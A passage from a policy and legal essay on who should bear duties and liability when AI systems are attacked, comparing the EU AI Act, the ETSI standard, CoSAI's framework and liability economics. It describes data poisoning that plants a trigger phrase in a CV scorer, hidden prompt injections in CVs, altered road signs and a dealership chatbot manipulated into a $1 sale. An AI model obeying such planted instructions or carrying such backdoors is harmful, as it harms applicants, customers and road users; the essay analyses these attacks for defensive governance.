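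### Does an open road move the burden?

Manufacturers can reasonably argue that others should share the responsibility. They did not put up the sign or alter it, they can't inspect every street, and no known method makes a camera system immune to every pattern. If they had to guarantee safety against any change to any road, they could not sell cars. Human drivers also depend on accurate signs.

But every manufacturer knows in advance that roads are open to anyone. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor quoted by Beene, said of such attacks that "you just have to access the world that we're in". The factory owner in the earlier comparison can trust the camera more by locking the door, but a car manufacturer can't control who has access to the road, which is a reason to trust the camera less. The manufacturer chose to sell a car for open roads, and it alone decides what the car does when a sign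 is wrong.

On the road, other parties therefore share responsibility, but the manufacturer still has a duty to expect tampering. That duty should cover kinds of tampering, since nobody can predict each individual sticker. A manufacturer should assume that some signs will be missing, false or altered, and show that no single one of these faults makes the car speed through a school zone, enter a junction blindly or brake violently on a motorway. It can assume that most signs are right, but the car's safety should not depend on any particular sign.

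The hardest cases are those in which a careful human would also crash. Suppose somebody steals the stop sign at a blind junction. A driver new to the area might drive straight through, so a car that did the same would meet a standard based on human drivers. That standard is too low for the manufacturer if the car had a map that listed the sign and its software ignored it. If the junction was too new to be on any map, most of the responsibility belongs to the thief, and to the city if it knew about the theft and left the junction unmarked.

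The road authority's duty should depend on what it knows. It can't be expected to recognise an attack on software, but it can replace a sign promptly once someone tells it which one is causing trouble. The fleet operator usually has that information first. The UN rules require manufacturers to monitor their cars and report on safety, but a report sent only to a vehicle regulator doesn't get the tape removed from the sign. Operators should also have to send the city's sign crew a photograph and the location on the day their cars detect the problem.

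## How laws, standards and industry frameworks divide the duties

The vehicle rules cover one kind of product. For other AI systems, companies have to consult the EU AI Act, voluntary security codes and industry frameworks. These instruments can be compared by who must secure the training data and who must secure the inputs under each.

An employer might buy a CV-scoring system from a software firm that built it on a language model trained by a third company. The system could go wrong because the model's training data included poisoned web pages that make it give a high score to any CV containing a certain rare phrase. It could also go wrong with sound training data if a candidate hides an instruction in her CV to recommend her, as in David C's example.

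### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

Recruitment is a high-risk use under the Act, so the Act's strictest rules apply. The software firm is the system's provider and the employer is its deployer.

The European Commission's *Article 10*, which includes the amendments of July 2026, sets the rules for training data. The provider must manage where the data comes from and how people label, clean and update it. The data must be relevant, representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. An example with a false label is an error, so this duty covers some poisoning. But Article 10 doesn't mention attacks. It requires providers to examine their data for biases and gaps, and a provider could do this carefully without finding a backdoor.

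Article 10 also fits the software firm badly. The firm can check the CVs it used for fine-tuning and testing, but another company chose the web pages used to train the language model and may never have published a list of them.

Article 15 deals with attacks. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, a high-risk system must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance. Paragraph 5 requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including:

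- **Data poisoning**, which manipulates the training data.
- **Model poisoning**, which manipulates pre-trained components used in training.
- **Adversarial examples**, defined as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

The software firm is therefore responsible for defending against both failures in the example: a poisoned model it bought, and a hidden sentence in a CV that the candidate wrote and the employer uploaded.

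The Act doesn't name prompt injection, but paragraph 5 probably covers a hidden sentence in a CV, because it is an input designed to cause a mistake. Whether the paragraph covers direct prompt injection is less clear, because a recruiter who types an overriding instruction is an authorised user, though the definition of adversarial examples doesn't depend on who sends the input.

Paragraph 4 covers accidents by requiring systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, including those in their environment. Nolte and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, conclude that the robustness and cybersecurity rules both require resilience against disruptions to a system's performance. They note that both attacks and unintentional causes can unexpectedly change a model's output, through either the inputs or the training data. A provider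 must therefore make its system cope with garbled CVs, whether or not someone garbled them on purpose.

Article 15 sets no maximum attack success rate. It requires the European Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and other relevant measures of performance, but does not mention cybersecurity in that list. Until regulators or standards bodies define what is "appropriate", each provider has to judge how much protection against hidden instructions is enough.

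### What the deployer has to do about inputs

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to ensure that input data is "relevant and sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose, but only "to the extent the deployer exercises control over the input data".

Article 10 applies the same two tests, relevance and representativeness, to training data. Both concern data quality and have little to do with attacks. An employer might breach Article 26(4) by giving the system CVs in a language it was not designed for. But a CV with a hidden instruction is as relevant and representative as any other, so the employer could upload it without breaching Article 26(4).

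Other parts of Article 26 are more useful against attacks. The deployer must monitor the system, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep any logs under its control for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using the system and inform the authorities and either the provider or the distributor.

The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions for use, so the provider can create security duties for the deployer. For example, the software firm could instruct employers to convert every CV to plain visible text before uploading it. An employer that ignored this would breach Article 26 even though the Act has no rule about hidden text. The firm would still have its own duty under Article 15, so it couldn't use the instructions to shift all responsibility to its customers.

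The Act therefore requires the provider to protect the system against attacks through inputs the provider doesn't control, while the deployer, which does control them, answers mainly for their quality. This is partly fair, because the software firm decides how its system reacts to a hidden sentence, and the words "where appropriate" mean the Act doesn't require a guarantee that nobody could give. But the employer decides whether the system takes CVs straight from a public form and whether it can reject candidates without a human decision. Article 26 gives the employer little specific guidance on how those choices affect the system's exposure to attack, unless the provider's instructions cover them.

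### The developer of the underlying model

The company that trained the language model falls under separate rules for general-purpose models. If the model has systemic risk, Article 55 requires the company to test the model by attacking it, assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents, and provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

Article 55 names neither data poisoning nor prompt injection. The required tests could cover both, but only where the company thinks these attacks could cause large-scale harm, and a few unfair job interviews probably would not qualify. Protecting the model's infrastructure keeps out thieves and intruders but doesn't stop the company's own crawler from collecting a poisoned page.

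The developer of a model without systemic risk has no duties under Article 55, but a software firm that builds on the model still has to defend against any poisoning of it.

### When the rules apply, and to what

The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The dates below come from the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

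| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models, including Article 55 | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| General-purpose models already on the market before 2 August 2025 | Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply |
| High-risk uses such as recruitment (Articles 10, 15 and 26) | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products (the same articles) | 2 August 2028 |

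The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the amendments, explains that delays in preparing technical standards and national supervision had made compliance more burdensome than expected. It also exempts a CV-scoring system already on the market before 2 December 2027 unless the system's design later changes significantly. A system intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The software firm could therefore sell a system to private employers in November 2027 and not have to comply with Article 15 for years.

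Many of the systems attacked in published tests are not high-risk. An email assistant or a shop's chatbot normally falls outside Articles 10, 15 and 26, however badly an attacker could misuse it. The amendments also clarified which "safety components" count. The European Union explains that a system does not perform a safety function if it serves only convenience, user assistance or quality control unrelated to safety. A camera that rejects badly painted parts on a production line would probably be exempt, while one that stops a machine when a hand gets too close would not.

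Cars are mostly exempt from the Act because they have their own approval rules. Under Article 2(2), only a few of the Act's provisions apply to high-risk systems in products approved under the EU's motor vehicle laws, and Articles 10, 15 and 26 are not among them. Articles 107 and 109 require the European Commission to take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes certain detailed vehicle rules about AI safety components. EU law will require a carmaker to secure its sign reader against altered signs only as far as those vehicle rules do.

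The requirements the Commission must consider include Articles 10 and 15 but not Article 26, which is in a different section of the Act. These requirements therefore don't give a robotaxi operator the deployer's duties to monitor the system and keep logs, and the vehicle rules would have to impose similar duties.

### The UK code and the ETSI standard

In January 2025 the British government published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) then published a technical specification in April and a full European Standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), in December.

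The standard builds on the UK code and on international guidelines led by British and American cyber agencies, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. Its definition of an end-user still refers to "the voluntary Code". CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, reports that national standards organisations formally reviewed and approved the standard, a step the earlier specification had not gone through. They had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw conflicting national standards. This gives the standard more authority but doesn't make it law, and following it does not by itself prove compliance with the AI Act.

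The code and the standard use the same roles:

- **Developers** create or adapt a model or system.
- **System operators** deploy or maintain it, like deployers under the AI Act.
- **Data custodians** control permissions for the data that a model or system uses, and the integrity of that data.
- **End-users** use the system at work or at home.
- **Affected entities** are other people and technologies that the system may affect.

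The ETSI standard warns that a developer will probably discover poisoned public data only after training, "if at all". It requires the developer to document where public data came from, how it obtained the data and how the model uses it. The record should include at least the source, such as a web address, and the time of collection. Like the provenance records that the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend, this documentation helps mainly with repair after poisoning is discovered.

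Under the standard, developers and system operators share the duty to secure inputs and must ensure that systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". Read literally, this duty is stricter than Article 15's "where appropriate", and nobody can fully meet it for a language model. Other provisions soften it. The standard states that AI systems will remain risky even with protective measures. Developers must tell operators about threats they can't resolve, and operators must pass that information to end-users.

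In the CV example, the model's developer would have to tell the software firm that hidden instructions sometimes work, and the firm would have to tell the employer. The employer could then have a recruiter read the CVs that the system ranks highest. The standard also requires developers and operators to give a system only the permissions it needs. It also requires operators to test the system before deployment, with the developers' support, and to log what the system and its users do.

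One provision comes close to dividing duties by control. Developers, data custodians and operators must check data and inputs and remove malicious content "based on their access" to them, and must do so again when they revise a model using feedback or continuous learning. Under this rule, the software firm would check the CVs it used for training, and the employer would check those it receives if the firm never sees them. The rule also covers Hillel and colleagues' thumbs-up attack. Its weakness is that a party with access may be unable to do the check, as when an employer has every CV but may not know how to find a hidden instruction.

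### One accountable party per component

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, wanted to end disputes in which a model's developer blames the configuration, the cloud company blames its customer, and the customer blames the model. Its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework*, approved on 26 May 2026, divides an AI system into five layers: business use, information, application, platform and model. The framework's central rule is that every component should have exactly one accountable party.

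The framework applies this to a chatbot that a prompt injection attack has caused to reveal customers' personal data from a connected database. It divides the failure among four parties:

| Party | Accountable for |
|---|---|
| Model provider | The model's susceptibility to prompt injection, and documenting its known weaknesses |
| Cloud or platform provider | Protections such as isolating one customer's processes from another's |
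| Application developer | Filters, input checks and controls on access to data |
| Deploying organisation | Classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot may access, and planning for incidents |

The example is consistent with the rule because the rule concerns components, and each of the four parties accountable for the leak is accountable for a different one. If the company allowed the chatbot to read only order numbers but a programming error let it read addresses too, the application developer has to fix the error. If the company allowed access to everything, the company has to change that decision. Both might have to act, and so might the model's developer.

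Other parts of CoSAI's framework are hard to reconcile with this rule. For highly autonomous agents, CoSAI gives the provider of the agent software "shared accountability" with the application developer for the agent's behaviour. Where a customer runs AI software on rented computers, CoSAI's table of cloud services marks the application layer as both "customer-owned" and "provider-managed". CoSAI defines the first as full accountability for the customer and the second as the provider owning and operating the layer.

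The most important exception for prompt injection is the documents that a system retrieves. CoSAI's table of accountability for prompts assigns accountability for these documents to the customer on rented computers and to the application developer in a finished product, but marks it as "shared" on a platform where customers build their own applications. If a poisoned page misleads an assistant built on such a platform, the customer and the platform provider could each say the other should have checked it.

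The table makes the customer accountable for user input on every kind of service. In one example CoSAI mentions, a member of the public manipulated a car dealership's chatbot into agreeing to sell a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. If the dealership is the "customer", it is accountable for what strangers type into its chatbot, which is reasonable because it decided what the chatbot could promise. The software firm in the CV example would probably welcome the same arrangement, because it would make the employer accountable for the candidate's hidden sentence. But the firm would still have to defend against that sentence under Article 15.

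Naming a single accountable party helps most during an incident, when somebody has to act first. It helps less in deciding whether that party did enough. A model provider, for example, can't make its model immune to prompt injection, so it can only show what it has done to reduce the risk. The framework requires such evidence, including model documentation and reports from teams that tested the model by attacking it. It sets no penalties and leaves consequences to laws, contracts and companies' own policies.

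### Google's risk map and customer terms

The risk map in Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) separates organisations that create models from those that use them in their products. These two roles are easier to apply than the eight in CoSAI's framework, but they give less guidance when the model company, software firm and employer are separate organisations.

CoSAI suggests an exercise that combines the two approaches. For each SAIF risk it names, including data poisoning, model evasion and prompt injection, a company would identify:

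- the main owner of the risk and any shared owners
- whoever puts the protective measures in place
- whoever checks that they work
- whoever has the authority to accept the remaining risk

CoSAI doesn't provide the answers. The last item is worth settling early because some risk of prompt injection will remain, and a company that hasn't decided who may accept that risk has probably accepted it by default.

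Contracts can turn these voluntary divisions into binding duties. CoSAI advises companies to specify consequences and remedies in their contracts with suppliers at each layer. ETSI recommends that contracts with cloud companies support its standard's requirements. A large bank may be able to negotiate such terms, but a small employer buying an off-the-shelf subscription usually has to accept the seller's terms or find another seller.

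Sellers' guidance to customers shows where sellers would like the boundary to be. AWS tells customers in its guidance that preventing prompt injection "lies with the customer." That guidance is separate from its contracts, but customers can learn from it what to expect in a dispute. CoSAI partly agrees with AWS, since it makes application developers responsible for filtering inputs and controlling access, but it also holds the model provider accountable for the model's susceptibility. When a customer uses one of Amazon's own models, Amazon is both the model provider and the host, so under CoSAI's division AWS's statement would put too much responsibility on the customer.

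### Where the instruments agree and conflict

| Instrument | Binding? | Who must secure training data | Who must secure inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Provider of the high-risk system | Provider of the high-risk system |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Yes, from the same dates | No duty | Deployer, for relevance and representativeness; it must also monitor the system |
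| AI Act, Article 55 | Yes, since August 2025 | Model provider, as far as poisoning creates systemic risk | Model provider, as far as attacks create systemic risk |
| UK code and ETSI standard | No | Developer, with data custodians and operators that have access | Developer and system operator |
| CoSAI framework | No | Mainly the model provider | Four parties, each for its own components |
| AWS guidance on prompt injection | Not by itself | Not covered | Customer |

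The laws, standards and frameworks that cover training data assign the main duty to secure it to the party that trains or supplies the model. Their disclosure requirements are also similar. ETSI and CoSAI require developers to document a model's weaknesses for the companies that use it, and the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to state its accuracy in the instructions for use.

Laws, standards and industry frameworks disagree about who should secure inputs. The AI Act gives the explicit duty to resist attacks to the provider, ETSI gives it to the developer and operator together, and AWS gives it to the customer. The best division depends on the defence. When an employer uses a model to screen CVs, only the model's developer can train it to ignore instructions in a CV, while the employer can have a person check every rejection. ETSI's joint duty allows for this but doesn't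 specify how much each party should do, so two companies could each rely on the other and both claim to have followed the standard.

The frameworks also disagree about fine-tuning. If the employer fine-tunes the language model on its own past hiring decisions, the European Commission's guidelines would rarely treat the employer as the provider of a general-purpose model, though Article 25 could make it the provider of the high-risk system. Under the ETSI standard, anyone who adapts a model is a developer, however small the change. One CoSAI table makes the model provider accountable for fine-tuning, but another gives the customer the job of managing training data.

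ETSI's division of duties fits Hillel and colleagues' results best, but it would be a heavy burden for an employer with 30 staff and 2,000 old CVs. A developer under the standard must keep an audit trail, run a separate environment for tuning and publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities.

### People outside the supply chain

None of these instruments binds the people who create or maintain what a system reads. The AI Act defines input data as data provided to a system or "directly acquired" by it, which covers a camera's picture of a street, but it places no duties on whoever put up the sign in the picture. A city that uses AI to manage road traffic may be the deployer of a high-risk system and have to monitor it, but the Act doesn't require the city to maintain its signs for other people's cars.

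Private users also have few duties. The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal activities. ETSI expects end-users to protect sensitive data, and CoSAI expects them to follow usage policies and report problems.

ETSI's data custodian role comes closest to covering the environment. Its definition includes any organisation that controls the integrity of data an AI system uses, and the standard mentions public databases as a possible source. Taken literally, the definition could make the operator of a public wiki a data custodian for every model trained on its pages, including models the operator doesn't know about. ETSI probably did not intend this, and the standard is voluntary, so the operator could ignore it anyway.

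There are good reasons not to give most of these people duties. The people who run the wiki earn nothing from the CV-scoring system and can't know it exists, and a candidate who hides instructions in her CV would not follow a code of practice. But a website's owner could easily delete a planted comment if someone reported it. The ETSI standard requires developers and operators to publish a way for outsiders to report vulnerabilities to them, but it doesn't require them to tell a website's owner when they find an attack on one of the site's pages.

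## Liability and the case for assigning duties by control

Regulations set out what companies must do before an attack, while liability rules determine who pays for the harm afterwards. A company that expects to pay has a reason to prevent the harm, so liability can improve security even where no regulation applies. For example, an assistant that answers a clinic's email may not count as high-risk under the AI Act, but patients might still sue if it sent their records to a stranger.

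### The cheapest preventer

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should minimize the sum of the harm from accidents and the expense of preventing them. One way is to make the "cheapest cost avoider" pay, the party that could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. That party then has to compare the price of a precaution with the harm it would otherwise pay for. A court needs to decide only who is in the best position to find the best precaution, without having to know what that precaution is.

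Calabresi's argument supports assigning duties by control, but it also limits the principle. A city could post a guard at every stop sign, and a developer could hire people to read every page of its training data. Neither precaution would be worth its cost, so the power to prevent harm isn't enough to create a duty.

The developer can usually prevent harm from training data most cheaply, because it can remove a poisoned document once for all its deployers. Inputs are harder because both the developer and the deployer can reduce the risk. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this kind of problem in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Drivers and pedestrians can both take care to avoid a collision, and the cheapest outcome may need some care from both. Pedestrians have less financial reason to be careful if drivers pay for every accident, and drivers have less if they never pay.

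### A worked example

Suppose a developer supplies a model for email assistants. Attacks on the assistants cause an average of $100,000 of harm a year to the customers of each deployer. There are two possible precautions:

- **Permission limits** cost each deployer $20,000 a year and remove 80% of the harm.
- **Better training** costs the developer $5 million a year and halves whatever harm remains.

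The table adds the cost of the precautions to the harm they fail to prevent. All the figures are invented.

| Precautions | Total with 200 deployers | Total with 2,000 deployers |
|---|---|---|
| None | $20 million | $200 million |
| Better training only | $15 million | $105 million |
| Permission limits only | $8 million | $80 million |
| Both | $11 million | $65 million |

With 200 deployers, permission limits alone are cheapest. With 2,000, it is worth paying for both precautions. For $N$ deployers, permission limits alone cost $40{,}000N$ in total, because each deployer spends $20,000 and $20,000 of harm remains. Both precautions together cost $5{,}000{,}000 + 30{,}000N$. The two totals are equal when

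$$10{,}000N = 5{,}000{,}000, \quad\text{so}\quad N = 500$$

With more than 500 deployers, the developer should improve its training. It has no more control over any email than it had with 200 deployers, but the same $5 million now protects more people. A developer's duty can therefore grow with its reach, even where it does not control the inputs.

The break-even point also depends on how many deployers actually set permission limits. Better training prevents $10,000 of harm at a deployer with limits and $50,000 at one without. If a share $s$ of the deployers set limits, better training prevents harm worth

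$$N\,\big[10{,}000\,s + 50{,}000\,(1-s)\big]$$

If only half of the deployers set limits, the break-even point falls from 500 deployers to about 167. A developer with 200 customers could skip the training if it knew that all of them set limits, but not if it knew that only half did. In deciding how far to rely on its deployers, the developer should plan for what they actually do, which it can find out, rather than what the manual tells them to do.

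The example leaves out how attackers respond. A thief stopped by permission limits at one company may try another company's assistant, so some of the harm prevented at one deployer may move to another. Better training protects all of a developer's customers, which makes it somewhat more valuable than it appears in the table, though attackers could still turn to another developer's model.

### How liability rules change the incentives

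Under strict liability, a party pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took too little care. In a 1947 case, the American judge Learned Hand expressed the test for negligence as a comparison:

$$B < P \times L$$

Here $B$ is the burden of a precaution, $P$ is the probability of the harm without it, and $L$ is the size of the loss. A party is negligent if it skips a precaution when $B$ is less than $PL$. The deployer in the example would fail this test if it saved $20,000 by skipping permission limits that would have prevented $80,000 of harm.

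The next table shows what each rule would encourage with 2,000 deployers.

| Who pays for the harm | What deployers do | What the developer does | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the deployer | Set limits | Does not improve training | $80 million |
| Always the developer | Do not set limits | Improves training | $105 million |
| Whoever skipped a worthwhile precaution | Set limits | Improves training | $65 million |

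Contracts could improve the first two results. If deployers always paid, better training would save each of them $10,000 a year, or $20 million in total, so together they could afford to pay the developer $5 million more for a safer model. But they would have to know the model was safer, which is one reason for developers to publish their attack tests. If the developer always paid, it could require its customers to set limits, but it would have to check that they did.

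Negligence produces the best result in the table, but only if courts know which precautions are worthwhile. Shavell also pointed out that negligence does little to discourage risky activities that people carry out carefully. Suppose an assistant is worth $25,000 a year to a small firm. Permission limits cost $20,000, and with better training $10,000 of harm remains. Together these exceed the assistant's value, but the firm will still use it, because it gains $5,000 and a careful firm does not have to pay for the $10,000 its customers lose.

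### When a stranger causes the failure

Siva Kumar and colleagues note that the main US anti-hacking law lets victims sue attackers, who can also be prosecuted. But the attacker may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay, so the victim is likely to look for a company to sue instead.

Siva Kumar and colleagues considered a consumer drone that injures someone after a manipulated image fools its recognition system. They saw two obstacles to holding the manufacturer liable. First, there was no industry standard for protecting a model against such images, so courts could not easily tell a careless manufacturer from a careful one. Second, the supply chain made it hard to establish which part had failed, since the manufacturer might have taken a model published by academics, converted it to different software and run it on a commercial cloud service. Courts had generally not held software vendors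 liable for ordinary hacking under product liability law, though the wider range of harm from AI products might change that.

The lack of standards is less severe than it was in 2018. ETSI has published baseline requirements, and researchers now compare models under the same conditions. In the Gray Swan competition, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded about 17 times as often as attacks on Claude Opus 4.5. A victim of such an attack could cite figures like these to argue that a safer model was available. Courts don't have to accept such figures, and a developer could reply that the test did not resemble the customer's product.

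*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) reports on a July 2022 workshop of specialists in law, security and AI from industry, government and universities. It explains why American courts almost never give a clear ruling on liability for security failures. The victim may have trouble showing that the company owed them a duty of care. Under the economic loss rule, courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. Software contracts commonly disclaim warranties, and federal courts dismiss cases when the claimant can't show a sufficiently concrete injury. With so few rulings on ordinary software, courts have little precedent to apply to AI.

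Regulators can act in some cases where victims can't. Musser and colleagues suggest that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could accuse a company of deception if it advertised a model as robust when the model had foreseeable weaknesses. The FTC also claims the power to punish companies for inadequate security, but its authority to do so is less certain. The workshop's participants did not want comprehensive liability legislation at that stage, because they thought too little was known about how existing law would apply.

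American law has moved a little since then. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge allowed product liability claims over a chatbot to proceed. But that case concerned the chatbot's conversations with a teenager who later killed himself, and did not involve an attacker.

An attacker's involvement can help a company defend itself against liability. Qi and colleagues compare two companies under American law. The first released a model without safeguards and could well be liable for the harm the model caused. The second followed best practice, but users deliberately got around the safeguards and used the model to cause harm. A court might find that the users' actions broke the causal link between the second company and the harm. That company could also argue that the industry had no settled practice for stopping such attacks, so there was no standard it had failed to meet.

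This defence is weaker for indirect prompt injection. The users in the case that Qi and colleagues describe meant to cause harm, while the user of an email assistant may be the victim. A company should also expect malicious emails when it connects an assistant to an inbox. American courts have sometimes held landlords liable for break-ins that better locks would have prevented, and a claimant could argue that an assistant with unlimited permissions is similar. The argument about settled practice has a worse problem, because an industry would benefit from failing to agree on a standard.

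The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. An act by a third party that contributed to the damage does not by itself reduce the manufacturer's liability, but fault by the injured person can.

Suppose a new car runs a stop sign that a stranger has covered with stickers, and hits a cyclist. The manufacturer can't escape liability just by blaming the stranger. But the cyclist still has to show that the car was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. The dispute therefore comes back to how much tampering a manufacturer should prepare for.

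The directive will do less for victims of office software. It compensates individuals for injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data, with exceptions for property and data used for professional purposes. A company can't use it if its assistant emails invoices to a thief, and neither can a customer whose only complaint is that the assistant leaked personal information. Those victims have to rely on contracts, data protection law or each country's ordinary negligence rules.

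### The case for joint liability

*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) argues that the EU should rely more on liability and less on detailed rules set in advance. A company that must correct unlawful results has to know what data went into its system and how to retrain it. The paper proposes dividing liability according to how a system is deployed and why its data went wrong.

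| Cause of the problem | System deployed once | System updated continuously |
|---|---|---|
| Outside events, such as data going out of date | Developer | Developer |
| Strategic behaviour, such as an attack | Deployer | Developer and deployer jointly |

Their example of a system deployed once is a camera that reads number plates at a car park. If the country redesigns its plates, the developer should supply an update. If someone drives in with a fake plate, the car park operator should bear the loss. Their example of a continuously updated system is a chatbot that learns from its users. Both the developer of the language model and the company that offers the chatbot should be liable for attacks, because users' data flows back into the system and both companies can affect what happens to it.

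Kretschmer and colleagues give several reasons for sharing liability. The company that deals with the user may lack the knowledge or technical power to correct the model. The developer can't retrain the model after every complaint, so the two companies may need to work out a quicker fix together. Putting too much burden on developers would favour large firms, which can absorb legal risk more easily, and might steer development towards uses for which developers have little liability. They also wanted to stop developers from using contracts to pass the duty to correct unlawful results down to their customers.

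The argument is convincing for chatbots that learn from users, where Hillel and colleagues showed that a few hundred malicious ratings can change a model. It is less convincing for systems deployed once. Read literally, the table makes the car park's operator liable if the plate reader contains a backdoor, because poisoning is also strategic behaviour. Yet only the developer could have inspected the training data. For a private car, the deployer would be the owner, who has even less control over the software. A better rule for these systems would make the developer liable for poisoned training data and the operator liable for misuse it can prevent, for example by having a guard check for fake plates.

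Continuous updating is also a poor test of responsibility because the developer chooses whether to update. If issuing updates made a developer jointly liable for attacks, it could avoid liability by not issuing them, and its customers would lose the security fixes. The table should at least treat a developer that could have updated its system the same as one that did.

The matrix also doesn't specify how two companies should divide the damages. Under one common form of joint liability, the victim can collect the full amount from either company, which can then recover a share from the other. This protects the victim if one company is bankrupt. But splitting the damages equally would weaken both companies' incentives to prevent harm. In the worked example, once the developer has improved its training, permission limits prevent $40,000 of harm at each deployer. A deployer that pays for half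 the harm would save only $20,000, exactly what the limits cost, so it would gain nothing by setting them. The developer would also keep only half the benefit of better training, so it would need 1,000 deployers instead of 500, all with limits, to recover the cost of that training.

A court can avoid this by basing each company's share of the liability on what it failed to do. A deployer that gave an assistant unlimited permissions should pay for the harm that permission limits would have prevented, even if the developer was careless too.

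### What 272 experts thought

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts on who should deal with 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. The survey ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three rounds. For each risk they knew about, the experts rated seven kinds of organisation or person from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible).

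In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave developers of general-purpose models, governments, regulators and standards bodies a median responsibility rating of 4 or 5 on nearly every risk. They mostly gave people affected by AI decisions a 2 or 3, although they considered them and AI users the most vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues call this difference a "responsibility gap". It is not necessarily a fault, since they observe that engineers and regulators are also responsible for protecting airline passengers. But they think that AI, unlike aviation, has few binding standards or liability rules to make the responsible parties act.

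One of the 24 risks was attacks on security weaknesses in AI systems, and 103 of the experts listed this as an area of expertise. NHI Mgmt Group's *AI risk ownership and the developer accountability gap*, relying on a summary by the company ZioSec, reports full consensus among the experts that developers have primary responsibility for this risk, with users rated much lower. This account is second-hand, but a dissenting expert quoted in the study also said the consensus was that model developers have primary responsibility.

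That expert called the consensus "wrong-headed", arguing that the weakness lies in the deployed system, not the model, and that nobody expects a system to secure itself. In this view, the deployer should manage known and unknown weaknesses. A developer that offers its model as a service is also a deployer, and is responsible in that role. The expert added that it is already hard to hold software vendors responsible for weaknesses in ordinary software.

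The dissent is right about permissions. A model can't send a file unless somebody has connected it to a tool that sends files. But the model's training affects how often it tries to send one, and the deployer of a hosted model can't change that training. The comparison with ordinary software doesn't settle what the law should be, because courts' reluctance to hold software vendors liable may be part of the reason so much software is insecure.

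Another expert, writing about privacy, argued that responsibility should follow control over exposure and the relationship with the people whose data is at stake. This expert gave the deployer primary responsibility because it chooses the model, decides how long to keep records and controls who can see them. The two comments come close to the principle of assigning duties by control. Both place the main duty on deployers, while the panel as a whole placed it on developers.

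The survey can't show which of these views is right. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a combination of obligation, capability and causal influence, and asked for a single rating. An expert who gave developers a 5 may have meant that developers can prevent attacks, ought to prevent them, or cause the weakness. The researchers acknowledge that disagreement about responsibility is largely about values, which more data would not resolve. The panel also included few people who would have to carry out the duties. Only 4% of those who stated their type of employer worked for a frontier AI company. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, though the researchers say it did not influence the analysis.

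The ratings are better evidence of what specialists expect than of how a court should divide liability. They do show that few specialists would accept developers leaving security entirely to their customers.

### Giving up control to avoid a duty

If duties depend on control, a company can reduce its duties by giving up control. A developer could publish its model's parameters and say that it can no longer filter inputs. A deployer could keep no logs and say that it never knew about any attacks.

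The law can deal with some of this by considering the control a company had when it made the choice. A developer has full control over its model until it publishes the parameters, so a court can ask what it did before then. In the worked example, better training is just as valuable if the 2,000 deployers run their own copies, as long as they use the improved version. A deployer that could cheaply have kept logs should not benefit from having none.

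Kretschmer and colleagues point out that open-source systems can be more secure because outsiders can inspect and repair them, so publishing a model is not necessarily careless. They would place liability first on the deployer that adapts an open model for its own purpose. That is reasonable for harm that the adaptation causes, such as the insecure code that Hillel and colleagues produced by fine-tuning, but less reasonable for a backdoor that was already in the model.

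Open release also makes a developer's reach hard to predict. A student who publishes a small model can't know whether five people or 5,000 companies will use it, and can't afford $5 million of training either way. A duty that grows with reach should therefore start small and increase only when the developer can see that many organisations depend on the model.

### Deployers that cannot pay

Liability gives a firm little reason to prevent harm if the firm could never pay the damages. Suppose a firm faces a 20% chance each year of a $500,000 data leak, and spending $20,000 on permission limits would cut that chance to 4%. For a large company, the limits reduce expected damages from $100,000 a year to $20,000, so they are worth buying. A dental practice with $50,000 in assets can lose no more than that, so the limits reduce its expected loss only from $10,000 to $2,000. The practice would be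 spending $20,000 to save $8,000, even though the limits would prevent an average of $80,000 a year in harm to patients.

Compulsory insurance is one solution. An insurer that had to cover the full $500,000 would charge the practice more if the practice did not set limits. Saeri and colleagues mention mandatory insurance, liability and regulation as ways to make companies bear costs that now fall on others. But insurers would need reliable figures on how often attacks succeed, and such figures are scarce for products in normal use.

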